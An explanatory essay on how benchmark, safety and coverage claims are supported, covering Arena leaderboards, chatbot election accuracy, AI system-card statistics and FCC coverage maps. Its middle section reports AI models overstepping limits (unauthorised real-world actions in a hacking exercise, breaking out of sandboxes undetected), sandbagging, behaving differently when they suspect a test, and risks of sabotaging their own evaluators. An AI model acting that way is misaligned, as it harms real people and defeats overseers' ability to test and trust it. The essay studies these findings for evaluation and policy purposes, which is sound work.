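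One of the disagreements is mostly about which models count as open. Arena complained that the paper put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard when the true figure was 40.9%. The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and the paper lists another 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download. The two categories total 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

### The best of 27

Singh and colleagues simulated how much a company raises its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and combined the effect of picking a better version with the effect of picking one that got lucky votes.

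The luck can be calculated separately. Suppose a company tests 27 versions that are all equally good. Each measured score equals the true score plus a random error, and the standard error is the typical size of that error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each version has a 97.5% chance of scoring less than 1.95 standard errors above its true value. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.975 to the 27th power, or about 50%. The best score therefore has an even chance of being at least 1.95 standard errors too high, and on average it is 2.0 standard errors too high.

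Arena estimated the bias at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5 points. The scores of the two identical Cohere models were much less precise, with a standard error of about 11 points if Arena's margins are the usual 95% confidence margins.

| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | With a 5-point standard error | With an 11-point standard error |
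|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6 points | 13 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 points | 25 points |

Arena is right that luck alone adds far less than 100 points to a score, and that this excess shrinks as new votes come in. Four times as many votes would halve it. But the lead at the top of a leaderboard can be smaller than 10 points, and a company is most likely to advertise its rank in the first few days after a launch.

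Arena also argued that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if the company then sells the model that won. But Meta released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one that had ranked second on Arena. When Arena added the released version, it came 32nd. Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the ranked version "to optimize for human preference" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). More votes would not have corrected the second-place ranking, because it was accurate for the customised version.

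Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the selective publication of scores. Someone who sees one good result in a launch post can't tell whether it was the only attempt or the best of 27. Readers of POM's advertisements similarly didn't know about its larger trials.

Arena has since changed several rules. On September 18, 2025, it began marking scores "preliminary" until enough new votes come in if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release. Its original promise covered only companies that tested more than ten versions at once. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company that wants a score listed before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. Arena removes the listing if it finds a difference.

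It has also dealt with some biases in the votes. In September 2025 it started filtering out users with abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. It found that people in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that models did better if the earlier replies came from the same company, and it now corrects for both.

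Companies can still test many versions in private and withdraw the ones they don't like. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to cap the number of private versions, suggesting three at a time. Arena hasn't adopted either proposal. A company could itself disclose how many versions it tried.

### A dispute over voting information

Shortly before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots' answers to questions about how to vote. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT, according to McQue's (2026) *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

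Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface that programmers use to build Claude into their own software. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

Anthropic's objection is the right kind, because a voter who asks Claude a question will normally use the website or the app. NAD rejected Verizon's evidence from an empty stadium for much the same reason. But "may have been inactive" raises only a possibility, which the nonprofit addressed directly by checking the website. Unless Anthropic can show that the website does better, the nonprofit has the stronger case. Businesses also pay for the programmers' interface and may build voter-information tools on it, so results from that interface are relevant to a real product too. Developers generally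 run their own benchmarks outside the consumer app, so a developer that rejects an outsider's test on this ground should apply the same caution to the benchmark results it publishes at launch.

The definition of a wrong answer matters at least as much as the interface. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026), from ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, reports two failure rates for the same answers, depending on whether incomplete answers count as failures. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI that also counted bias and poor choice of sources. CyberScoop reports that in a follow-up test in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, two models made no errors, although ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time.

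| Test, all in 2026 | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three-state follow-up (CyberScoop) | Error | 0% |
| ISD | Inaccurate or outdated enough to mislead a voter | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good (McQue) | Wrong or outdated | 14% |
| ISD | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 29% |
| Forum AI (Bloomberg Government) | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI (Bloomberg Government) | Any fault in accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

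The tests used different questions and models, so the table can't show which one is right. It does show how much latitude a company would have in advertising a chatbot as reliable on elections. The claim "No errors in a test across three states" could be accurate even if the chatbot left out the name of a candidate a voter needed.

### Rules for quoting scores, and outside testers

The computer industry already has rules for quoting results from MLPerf, a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind MLPerf, has the companies that submit results review each other's entries before publication. Everyone in the "closed" division must run an equivalent model, while the "open" division allows changes to the model.

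A company that quotes an MLPerf result has to identify the benchmark, its version and the division. It must point out relevant differences when it compares two results, and say so if MLCommons hasn't verified a result. MLCommons owns the MLPerf name, so it can insist on corrections without waiting for a regulator. The same labelling rules would work for benchmarks that measure things other than speed. The owner of a reasoning benchmark, for example, could require anyone using the benchmark's name to state the model version, the harness, the amount of computation and the number of attempts.

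Outside testers can run every model the same way. The firm Artificial Analysis puts released models through a common set of benchmarks and combines the results into its Intelligence Index, on which Astra scored below Claude Fable 5.1. It also measures how quickly each service produces text, which is about the closest AI equivalent to megabits per second. Like RootMetrics, the firm uses its judgement to decide what to test and how to weight the results, and it revises those choices from time to time. An advertisement that quotes the index should therefore give the version and date.

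Epoch AI writes its own benchmarks and also tests released models. Its test of o3 on FrontierMath showed how useful this can be, but the benchmark also raised doubts about Epoch AI's independence. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which many outsiders learned only after OpenAI announced its 25% score. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open about the arrangement, and it withheld a set of problems from OpenAI. A developer that quotes a benchmark it paid for should have to disclose the connection, as NAD told AT&T to do with its drive tests.

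## What evidence can support a claim that an AI system is safe

Anthropic states in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it tested the model for several kinds of risk, that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests", and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. These statements appear within about two pages and in much the same tone, but they need very different evidence.

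A developer that says it ran safety tests is making a claim about process. If it reports how often the model refused harmless requests, it is making a claim about measured behaviour. A claim that catastrophic harm is unlikely is about outcomes, and is by far the hardest to support because it covers everything that might happen once people use the model.

### From test results to risk ratings

A company can support a process claim with dated records, but a well-documented test may still be a poor one. Process claims can also make an evaluation seem more independent than it was. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses AI models, notes that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of the Claude Mythos 5.2 evaluation before METR approved the final text.

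A claim about measured behaviour needs a count and a description of the conditions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was running a hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 35%. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. The figure is good evidence about that exercise but much weaker evidence about how the model behaves when an ordinary customer asks for help with a spreadsheet.

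Evidence about catastrophes is necessarily indirect, so a developer making an outcome claim has to combine its test results with assumptions about who will use the model, what the safeguards will catch and how bad a failure would be.

Developers often move from one level to the next without telling the reader. Anthropic writes in the Opus 5.5 card that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" (a jailbreak is a trick that gets around a model's safeguards). This describes the result of a search, so its value depends on how hard people looked, but many readers will take it to mean that no such jailbreak exists.

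Test results and risk ratings can move in opposite directions. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic at first rated the risk from misalignment "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, and on June 25, 2026 it corrected the summary to "very low". After the cybersecurity incidents disclosed that summer, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", and it kept that rating for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mythos 5.2 therefore started with a worse rating than Mythos 5 had, yet it did far better on a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from everything else. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

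This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because a risk rating should also reflect how capable a model is, what monitoring would catch and how unsure the company is. The incidents gave Anthropic good reason to be less sure. But a reader can't infer "low" from "3.1%", or "3.1%" from "low", without knowing the rest of the argument.

### How much a clean record proves

A developer may run a safety test many times and see no failures at all. Suppose the true failure rate is *p*, the trials are independent, and they represent the way people will use the system. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time is hard to believe after a clean record, so the highest rate still worth considering is the one for which

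(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the clean record doesn't show that. A single failure raises the bound by more than half.

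| Number of trials | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.047% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.6 in 100,000 |

A result of 0%, like the one OpenAI reported for Astra's unauthorised actions, therefore means little without the number of trials. The upper bound on the true rate is about 6% after 50 runs with no unauthorised actions, and 0.06% after 5,000.

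### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions for hospital staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, it advertised two error rates: under 0.001% for hallucinations it called "critical", and under 1 in 100,000 for those it called "severe". (A hallucination is an output that is incorrect or misleading. The two limits are the same number written in different ways.)

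To support a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000, the company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. It had enough summaries, having announced that its software had produced more than 5.4 million, but someone has to compare each one with the patient's records. If that takes a clinician five minutes, 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. A company could use another program to check them, but if the program catches only half of the severe errors, 300,000 clean results support only a rate below 1 in 50,000.

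The rate matters because hospitals use so many summaries. At exactly 1 severe error per 100,000, the 5.4 million summaries would contain about 54 severe errors. If the true rate were ten times higher, they would contain about 540, but a hospital that read a few hundred summaries before buying the product would probably see no difference.

In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces, in what the state called the first agreement of its kind. The Texas Attorney General's office said that at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces their patients' data in real time, and that the company's advertised metrics were "likely inaccurate". Pieces paid nothing but agreed to explain prominently in its marketing what its metrics mean. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the company could instead have an outside auditor substantiate them.

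Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its stated hallucination rate is accurate. It also said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement lasts five years, but the state can cancel it after one year if Pieces asks.

The choice between explanation and audit seems sensible for a measure that the seller invented. A hospital can't interpret a "severe hallucination rate" until it knows which errors count as severe and who decides. But a clear definition doesn't make the rate true, and the most useful disclosure would be how many summaries someone had checked. If Pieces had checked 10,000 and found no severe errors, it could have advertised a rate below 3 in 10,000, which sounds much less impressive than the rate it did advertise.

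### Why real tests prove less than the formula suggests

The 3/*n* formula is optimistic for most AI systems, first because it assumes that trials resemble use. Some users search for failures on purpose. Suppose one prompt in ten million bypasses a model's safeguards. A random sample of 300,000 prompts has a 97% chance of missing it, but a determined attacker might find it in an afternoon and post it online. In December 2025 the British government announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. The time its testers needed to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, about a 40-fold increase. When someone is trying to cause a failure, the hours of skilled effort they need are a better measure than a failure rate.

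Trials are also rarely independent. A tester who wants 300,000 trials will probably write a few hundred prompts and vary them automatically. If there are 300 prompts with 1,000 variations each, and the model fails on either all variations of a prompt or none, the tester effectively has only 300 independent trials. The upper bound is then 1%, a thousand times higher than 300,000 independent trials would give. Real models fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and readers can't tell where if a company reports only the total number of trials.

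The system may change after the test. Pogorelec also reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. That could well be true if most of the requests that are no longer blocked were harmless, but a clean record for the old safeguards would not prove that the new ones are as robust.

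Tests can also understate what a model can do. Testers may give it poor tools or too little time, or the model may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Apollo Research (2026), a firm that tests models for deception, the European Union's code of practice requires AI developers to use methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging and to leave a safety margin for uncertainty when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Companies sometimes depend on the models themselves for testing. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy brief, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped to debug the systems that evaluated them, and warns that a misaligned model could use that access for sabotage.

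Finally, a count of failures is only as reliable as the search that produced it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of model runs, and found three incidents. It found a fourth in transcripts that belonged in this group but that an automated search had overlooked. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

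Four incidents in 481 million runs is a tiny failure rate, partly because about 98% of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no obvious way to break into anything outside. Among the first 141,000 transcripts, where Anthropic thought access was possible, the rate was about 1 in 47,000. In AISI's exercise with Mythos 5, it was about 1 in 5. These rates don't measure the same thing, because the models and tests differed, but a company that wanted to reassure people could pick the denominator that gave the lowest rate.

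A few of these choices make a model look worse. Testers often switch safeguards off or weaken the sandbox because they want to see failures. When AISI asked Mythos 5.2 to try to escape from its weakest simulated sandbox, the model refused in 64% of runs. 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, which is about 16% of all runs. Neither success rate is an estimate of how often the model would try to escape unasked. Overall, though, a developer that quotes 3/*n* without a correction usually claims too much.

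### Evaluation awareness

More trials can't solve the problem of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it may be under test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a million trials without a failure show only how it behaves when it suspects one. A broadband provider could similarly distort its results by giving priority to the FCC's test traffic. But the provider's managers would have to decide to cheat, whereas a model could behave differently in tests without anyone at the developer intending it or knowing.

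AISI found that in 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This doesn't mean the model believed it was being evaluated, and a sensible person given an odd task might wonder too. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

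*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings to judge whether it was treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice. Anthropic found strong signs of this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema credits Anthropic for measuring this but objects that it gives readers almost no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

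That estimate could make an enormous difference. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and suspects one in a share *a* of the trials. If its failure rate in the other trials is *q*, the measured rate is (1 − *a*) × *q*. Take Mythos 5.2's 3.1% on the sandbox test:

| Share of trials in which suspicion prevents misbehaviour | Failure rate when the model suspects nothing |
|---|---|
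| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 96% | 78% |

The last row is a worst case and almost certainly far too high. Its percentage comes from a different test, and it assumes that even a passing thought about evaluation guarantees good behaviour. But someone who knows only that the result was 3.1% can't tell which row is closest to the truth.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation may also behave worse, because it has less reason to hold back if it believes nobody can get hurt. A test might then exaggerate the danger. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's study of its July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. They don't accept this as an excuse, because Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered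 that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

This advice seems right, but it means that when the model suspects a test, failure is stronger evidence than good behaviour. Failure shows that the model will do the harmful thing in at least some circumstances, possibly including real ones it mistakes for tests, while good behaviour may show only that it detected what the testers wanted.

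Mythos 5.2's improvement on the sandbox test is therefore hard to interpret. Better training could explain the fall from 39% to 3.1%, but so could a greater tendency to notice tests. Anthropic and AISI have already disagreed in a similar way about why other newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a rerun of the July exercise, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If training is responsible, the model should behave just as well in trials where it shows no sign of suspecting a test. Developers could help distinguish the two explanations by publishing the failure rate for those trials separately.

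Even this would be imperfect, since researchers can't always detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested. A June 2026 review, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, describes a Mythos model that acted as if it were being tested but showed no sign of this in its written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers conclude that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

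### Safety cases

If no single test can establish that a system is safe, a developer needs an argument that combines several kinds of evidence. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Other industries have used safety cases for decades. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain required offshore operators to write safety cases and get a regulator to accept them.

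Requiring an operator to argue that its platform is safe puts the burden of proof on the operator. A regulator who finds a flaw in the argument can reject it without having to prove that the platform will explode. A system card doesn't put that burden on the developer, who can list forty test results and leave readers to decide what they show.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main arguments an AI developer could make for a model's safety. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it wouldn't cause one even though it could, or, in the future, that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. Evaluation awareness most weakens the argument that the model wouldn't cause harm, because that argument assumes the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. An argument from safeguards can be less affected,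 provided the testers assume that the model is trying to get past the safeguards. An argument from inability is convincing for weak models but gets harder to make every few months.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes close to a safety case. It argues for its "low" rating through eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment that affects everything a model does and has gone unnoticed is "very unlikely". Four other claims support Claim 3. Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely", two arguments from how Anthropic trains its models each make it "somewhat unlikely", and Anthropic's alignment tests make it "unlikely".

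Whether four such claims justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose two checks would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss it 4% of the time. If both fail because the model recognises tests, both may miss it close to 20% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. That would weaken both the evidence from earlier models and the evidence from the new tests.

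The numbered structure does help an outsider who wants to object. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing down any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A similar result for a Claude model would count directly against Claim 1, because a model that can reason without writing can also plan without writing. Readers could then see which later claims depended on Claim 1.

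#### Criticisms of safety cases

People who want a system approved usually write the case for approving it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was riddled with errors and had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for thirty years was safe anyway. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages them to look for confirming evidence, when they should look for ways it could be dangerous.

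Defenders reply that someone else should attack the case. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims, such as that monitors cover every place where the company uses its own models. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Embedded evaluation answers much of the objection, though evaluators who need a company's permission to enter will be reluctant to criticize it too harshly.

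A second criticism is that the final judgement remains subjective however many claims are numbered. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a close reading of Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is still low but calls such assessments "a function of vibes". In this account, the company gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up a little, and then the company decides whether this matters. Mowshowitz thinks that most of these decisions turn out well. The description is fair, and a safety case can't remove the judgement. But it can require the company to commit in advance to what would change its mind, such as a sandbox failure rate above 10%, so that it can't adjust the standard after seeing the result.

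Some critics think that AI isn't ready for safety cases. An oil company can estimate how often a valve fails from the history of thousands of valves. There is no comparable history of AI systems that tried to deceive their makers, so a safety case for an advanced model could amount to well-organized guesswork. The best reply is that the developer then has no adequate basis for calling the risk low and shouldn't do so. This is a convincing rule for claims, but applying it to releases could keep every advanced model off the market.

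### Wording that matches the evidence

None of these limits prevents a developer from saying something useful about safety. They do restrict how far it can go.

| Evidence the developer holds | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Dated records of each test | "We ran these tests on this version before release." | "We have made sure the model is safe." |
| A failure rate, with the number of trials and the conditions | "It failed in 3% of 1,000 trials of this test, with safeguards off." | "It fails 3% of the time." |
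| 300,000 independent, representative outputs, all checked, with no severe error | "For this use and this version, severe errors are probably rarer than 1 in 100,000." | "It doesn't make severe errors." |
| A search for jailbreaks by skilled testers | "Testers found no general jailbreak in 200 hours." | "It can't be jailbroken." |
| Good behaviour in tests that the model may have recognised | "It behaved well in tests, but often suspected that they were tests." | "It will behave well in use." |
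| A safety case that independent reviewers have tried to break | "We judge the risk low for this use, under these assumptions." | "The risk is low." |

The wording in the middle column is longer and less effective as marketing, but most of it would fit in a launch post. Anthropic could report the 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 with the number of scenarios, the failure rate in those where the model showed no suspicion, and a statement that the sandbox was deliberately weak. If it doesn't know the failure rate without suspicion, it could say so in the same sentence.

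## Why the FCC's mobile coverage maps failed

In 2018 the FCC was preparing to spend up to $4.53 billion over ten years on mobile service in rural America through its Mobility Fund Phase II programme. Companies would bid in a reverse auction, in which whoever asks for the smallest subsidy to serve an area wins. The FCC didn't want to pay for service where a carrier already offered adequate 4G without a subsidy, so it asked the carriers for maps of their 4G coverage. The maps were badly wrong in some areas, and the FCC never held the auction.

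### A map made of predictions

A speed test measures a network at one place and time. Carriers can't test everywhere, so they draw coverage maps with a propagation model, which calculates how far the signal from each tower should reach, given the terrain, the trees and buildings in the way, and how busy the network is.

The FCC had collected mobile coverage maps for years, but each carrier made its own assumptions. For the Mobility Fund, the FCC ordered new maps, due in January 2018, based on some shared assumptions. Each carrier had to show where its model predicted a download speed of at least 5 Mbps outdoors. A phone had to have an 80% chance of getting that speed at the edge of a mast's range, which works out to about 92% across the whole area the mast serves. The model had to assume the network was running at 30% of capacity, and an engineer had to certify the result.

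In February 2018 the FCC used its mobile coverage maps to list the areas that qualified for subsidies. Everywhere else counted as served unless somebody proved otherwise. In Vermont, only 1,310 of about 25,000 square kilometres qualified.

### What a challenger had to do

Governments and other mobile companies could challenge the maps, while anyone else needed special permission. The FCC divided the country into squares one kilometre on each side. To win a square, a challenger had to:

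- test every carrier that claimed unsubsidised coverage there, because one good network was enough to disqualify the square
- buy a suitable service plan from each carrier, and a phone from the short list of models that the carrier had approved
- run the tests outdoors between 6 a.m. and midnight, close enough together to cover 75% of the disputed area
- submit every result, good or bad, with an engineer or official certifying the data under penalty of perjury

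To apply the 75% rule, the FCC's software drew a circle around each failed test and calculated how much of the square the circles covered. Each circle originally had a 250-metre radius, so a full square needed at least four tests. After rural carriers objected, the FCC increased the radius to 400 metres in April 2018 and acknowledged in *Connect America Fund; Universal Service Reform* (2018) that the first rule might be too burdensome. About three tests were then enough, according to the NH PUC's *FCC Mobility Fund Phase II Challenge Process, Condensed Notes* (2018), which record an FCC briefing in New Hampshire.

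The tests also had to be in the right places. Each test covered a circle with a radius of 400 metres, so tests along a road running straight through the middle of a square could cover up to 80% of its area. If the road ran along the edge, they could cover at most 40%, and the tester had to walk away from the road to cover more. The FCC made no allowance for land that testers couldn't reach.

Challengers had 150 days, which the FCC later extended by 90, to November 26, 2018 (FCC, *Connect America Fund Universal Service Reform-Mobility Fund*, 2018). A carrier didn't have to answer a challenge, but if it did, FCC staff would decide which side had the better evidence.

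### Vermont's road trip

In the autumn of 2018 Corey Chase, a telecommunications specialist for the state of Vermont, put six phones, each connected to a different carrier, in a state-owned Prius. Chase drove more than 6,000 miles in about six weeks, according to New England Public Media's *State Official Went Roaming Around Vermont To Test Cell Coverage Claims* (2019). Each phone tested its network every 20 seconds, or about every 360 metres at 40 miles per hour, and the trip produced 187,506 results. The phones cost about $3,000, according to Savage's *State tests cell phone coverage, challenges maps*.

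The tests reached 23% of Vermont's squares. At least one carrier delivered 5 Mbps in 7% of the state's squares, and none appeared to in 16%. Only 3% met the 75% rule, according to Telecompetitor, largely because main roads tended to cut across a corner of a square or run along its side. In the state's own tests, only about 750 of the 4,186 squares without adequate service met the rule, but the Vermont Department of Public Service's *Department of Public Service creates wireless coverage maps* quoted an official who said that all 4,186 "should now be eligible".

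Vermont makes up about 0.3% of the area of the 48 contiguous states, so covering the rest in the same way would have taken more than 300 trips the size of Chase's. Those trips would still have missed most of the squares.

Vermont reported that 96% of its tests of US Cellular, a regional carrier, fell short of 5 Mbps, compared with 77% for T-Mobile and 55% for Verizon. Vermont ran about 31,000 tests per carrier, but the FCC's national data contains only 3,071 tests of US Cellular in places where the company claimed coverage. Most of Vermont's US Cellular tests were therefore probably on roads the company had never claimed to cover, so the 96% figure is weaker evidence against its coverage map than it seems.

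### Twenty million tests and an investigation

Two months before the deadline, the FCC had received fewer than a million speed tests. By the deadline it had 20.8 million, all from 21 challengers, although 106 organisations had obtained access to the system. About 15.9 million of the tests were valid, certified and taken inside the areas that carriers claimed to cover. Of these, 87% measured below 5 Mbps and 66% recorded no download speed.

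Some small carriers had already given up on the process. Smith Bagley, which serves part of Arizona, told the FCC that Verizon's errors were so extensive that "the challenge process will not and cannot produce the necessary corrections". In December 2018 the FCC suspended the process and opened an investigation, which it described a year later in its *Mobility Fund Phase II Coverage Maps Investigation Staff Report*.

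FCC field agents drove nearly 10,000 miles in 12 states and ran 24,649 tests in areas that Verizon, T-Mobile and US Cellular claimed to cover. They drove most routes in both directions at different times so that they wouldn't mistake a brief fault for a gap in coverage. If the maps had been right, at least 80% of the tests should have reached 5 Mbps. Only 62.3% did, and no carrier reached 80% on any route.

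| Carrier | Change in mapped 4G area from its previous filing | Challengers' tests that reached 5 Mbps | FCC drive tests that reached 5 Mbps | FCC drive tests with no 4G signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | +1.4% | 12.4% | 64.3% | 16.2% |
| T-Mobile | −19.5% | 4.3% | 63.2% | 21.3% |
| US Cellular | +0.5% | 12.6% | 45.0% | 38.0% |
| AT&T | −19.1% | 23.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sprint | −18.1% | 22.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

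About three-quarters of the US Cellular tests recorded as having no 4G signal still connected to the company's older 2G or 3G network, which can happen when 4G is available but congested.

The agents also ran 5,916 stationary tests at 42 locations, most of them near the edge of a carrier's claimed coverage. The carrier met the 80% standard at 20 of the locations. At eight others, no test reached 5 Mbps. Four of these were in Arizona, where agents ran only three to five tests per location, so those results prove little. There is stronger evidence from Chester, Vermont, where all 155 tests of Verizon failed and all 169 tests of US Cellular succeeded.

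The agents chose their routes largely to check complaints, so 62.3% isn't an estimate of how accurate the maps were nationally. But repeated failures along long stretches of road showed that the maps had serious errors.

### What the challengers' tests could show

The challengers were right that the maps overstated coverage, but their own tests seem to have overstated the gaps. When FCC staff compared their tests with challengers' tests run within 100 metres of them, 54.8% of the staff's tests reached 5 Mbps, compared with only 22.2% of the challengers'.

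Some of the challengers' data was faulty. One challenger ran 72,877 tests in Kansas through a server in Roubaix, France, and every one failed. Another used two phones of the same model in much the same area. One phone reached 5 Mbps in 35 of 187,182 tests, and the other in nearly 19%. FCC staff found errors or inconsistencies affecting at least 15.4% of the data. Many challengers were rural carriers that could bid for subsidies if they won, so they had a reason to look for bad results. But faulty phones and different software could also explain much of the gap.

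The scoring system made this worse because only failed tests counted towards a challenge's provisional success. In a square on the edge of a mast's range, the network might work 80% of the time, exactly as the FCC required. A car at 40 miles per hour would cross the square in 56 seconds, and a phone that recorded a speed every second, as some challengers' phones did, would log about 11 failures. If the road ran through the middle, the circles around those failures could easily cover 75% of the square, and the challenge would provisionally succeed against an accurate map. By the FCC's count, 36% of challenged squares met the threshold for provisional success. When staff also took the successful tests into account, the figure fell to 16.2%.

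The challengers chose where to test, much as users of speed-test apps choose when to test. They disputed 126,164 squares, equal in area to about 2% of the territory Verizon alone claimed. Even perfect tests of those squares couldn't have established whether the rest of the map was right. By testing 1,000 randomly chosen squares instead, the FCC could have estimated, to within about 3 percentage points, how much of a carrier's map was wrong, though some squares would have been very hard to reach.

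The challengers' tests still revealed widespread failures, and the FCC's more careful tests confirmed that the problem was real.

### Why the maps were wrong

FCC staff couldn't explain every error, but they suspected three faults in the carriers' models. Some models probably counted signals that were too weak to deliver 5 Mbps. Some didn't allow for bottlenecks elsewhere in the network, such as a slow link between a cell tower and the internet. And some underestimated how much hills, trees and buildings block a signal.

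The FCC's specifications left room for these faults. The FCC fixed the speed, the probability of getting that speed and the load on the network, but it let carriers choose the signal strength and the allowance for obstacles. It also didn't require carriers to check their predictions against measurements. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, had proposed a higher probability and a heavier load, which would have produced maps showing less coverage. The FCC chose less demanding figures because it worried about subsidising places that already had good service.

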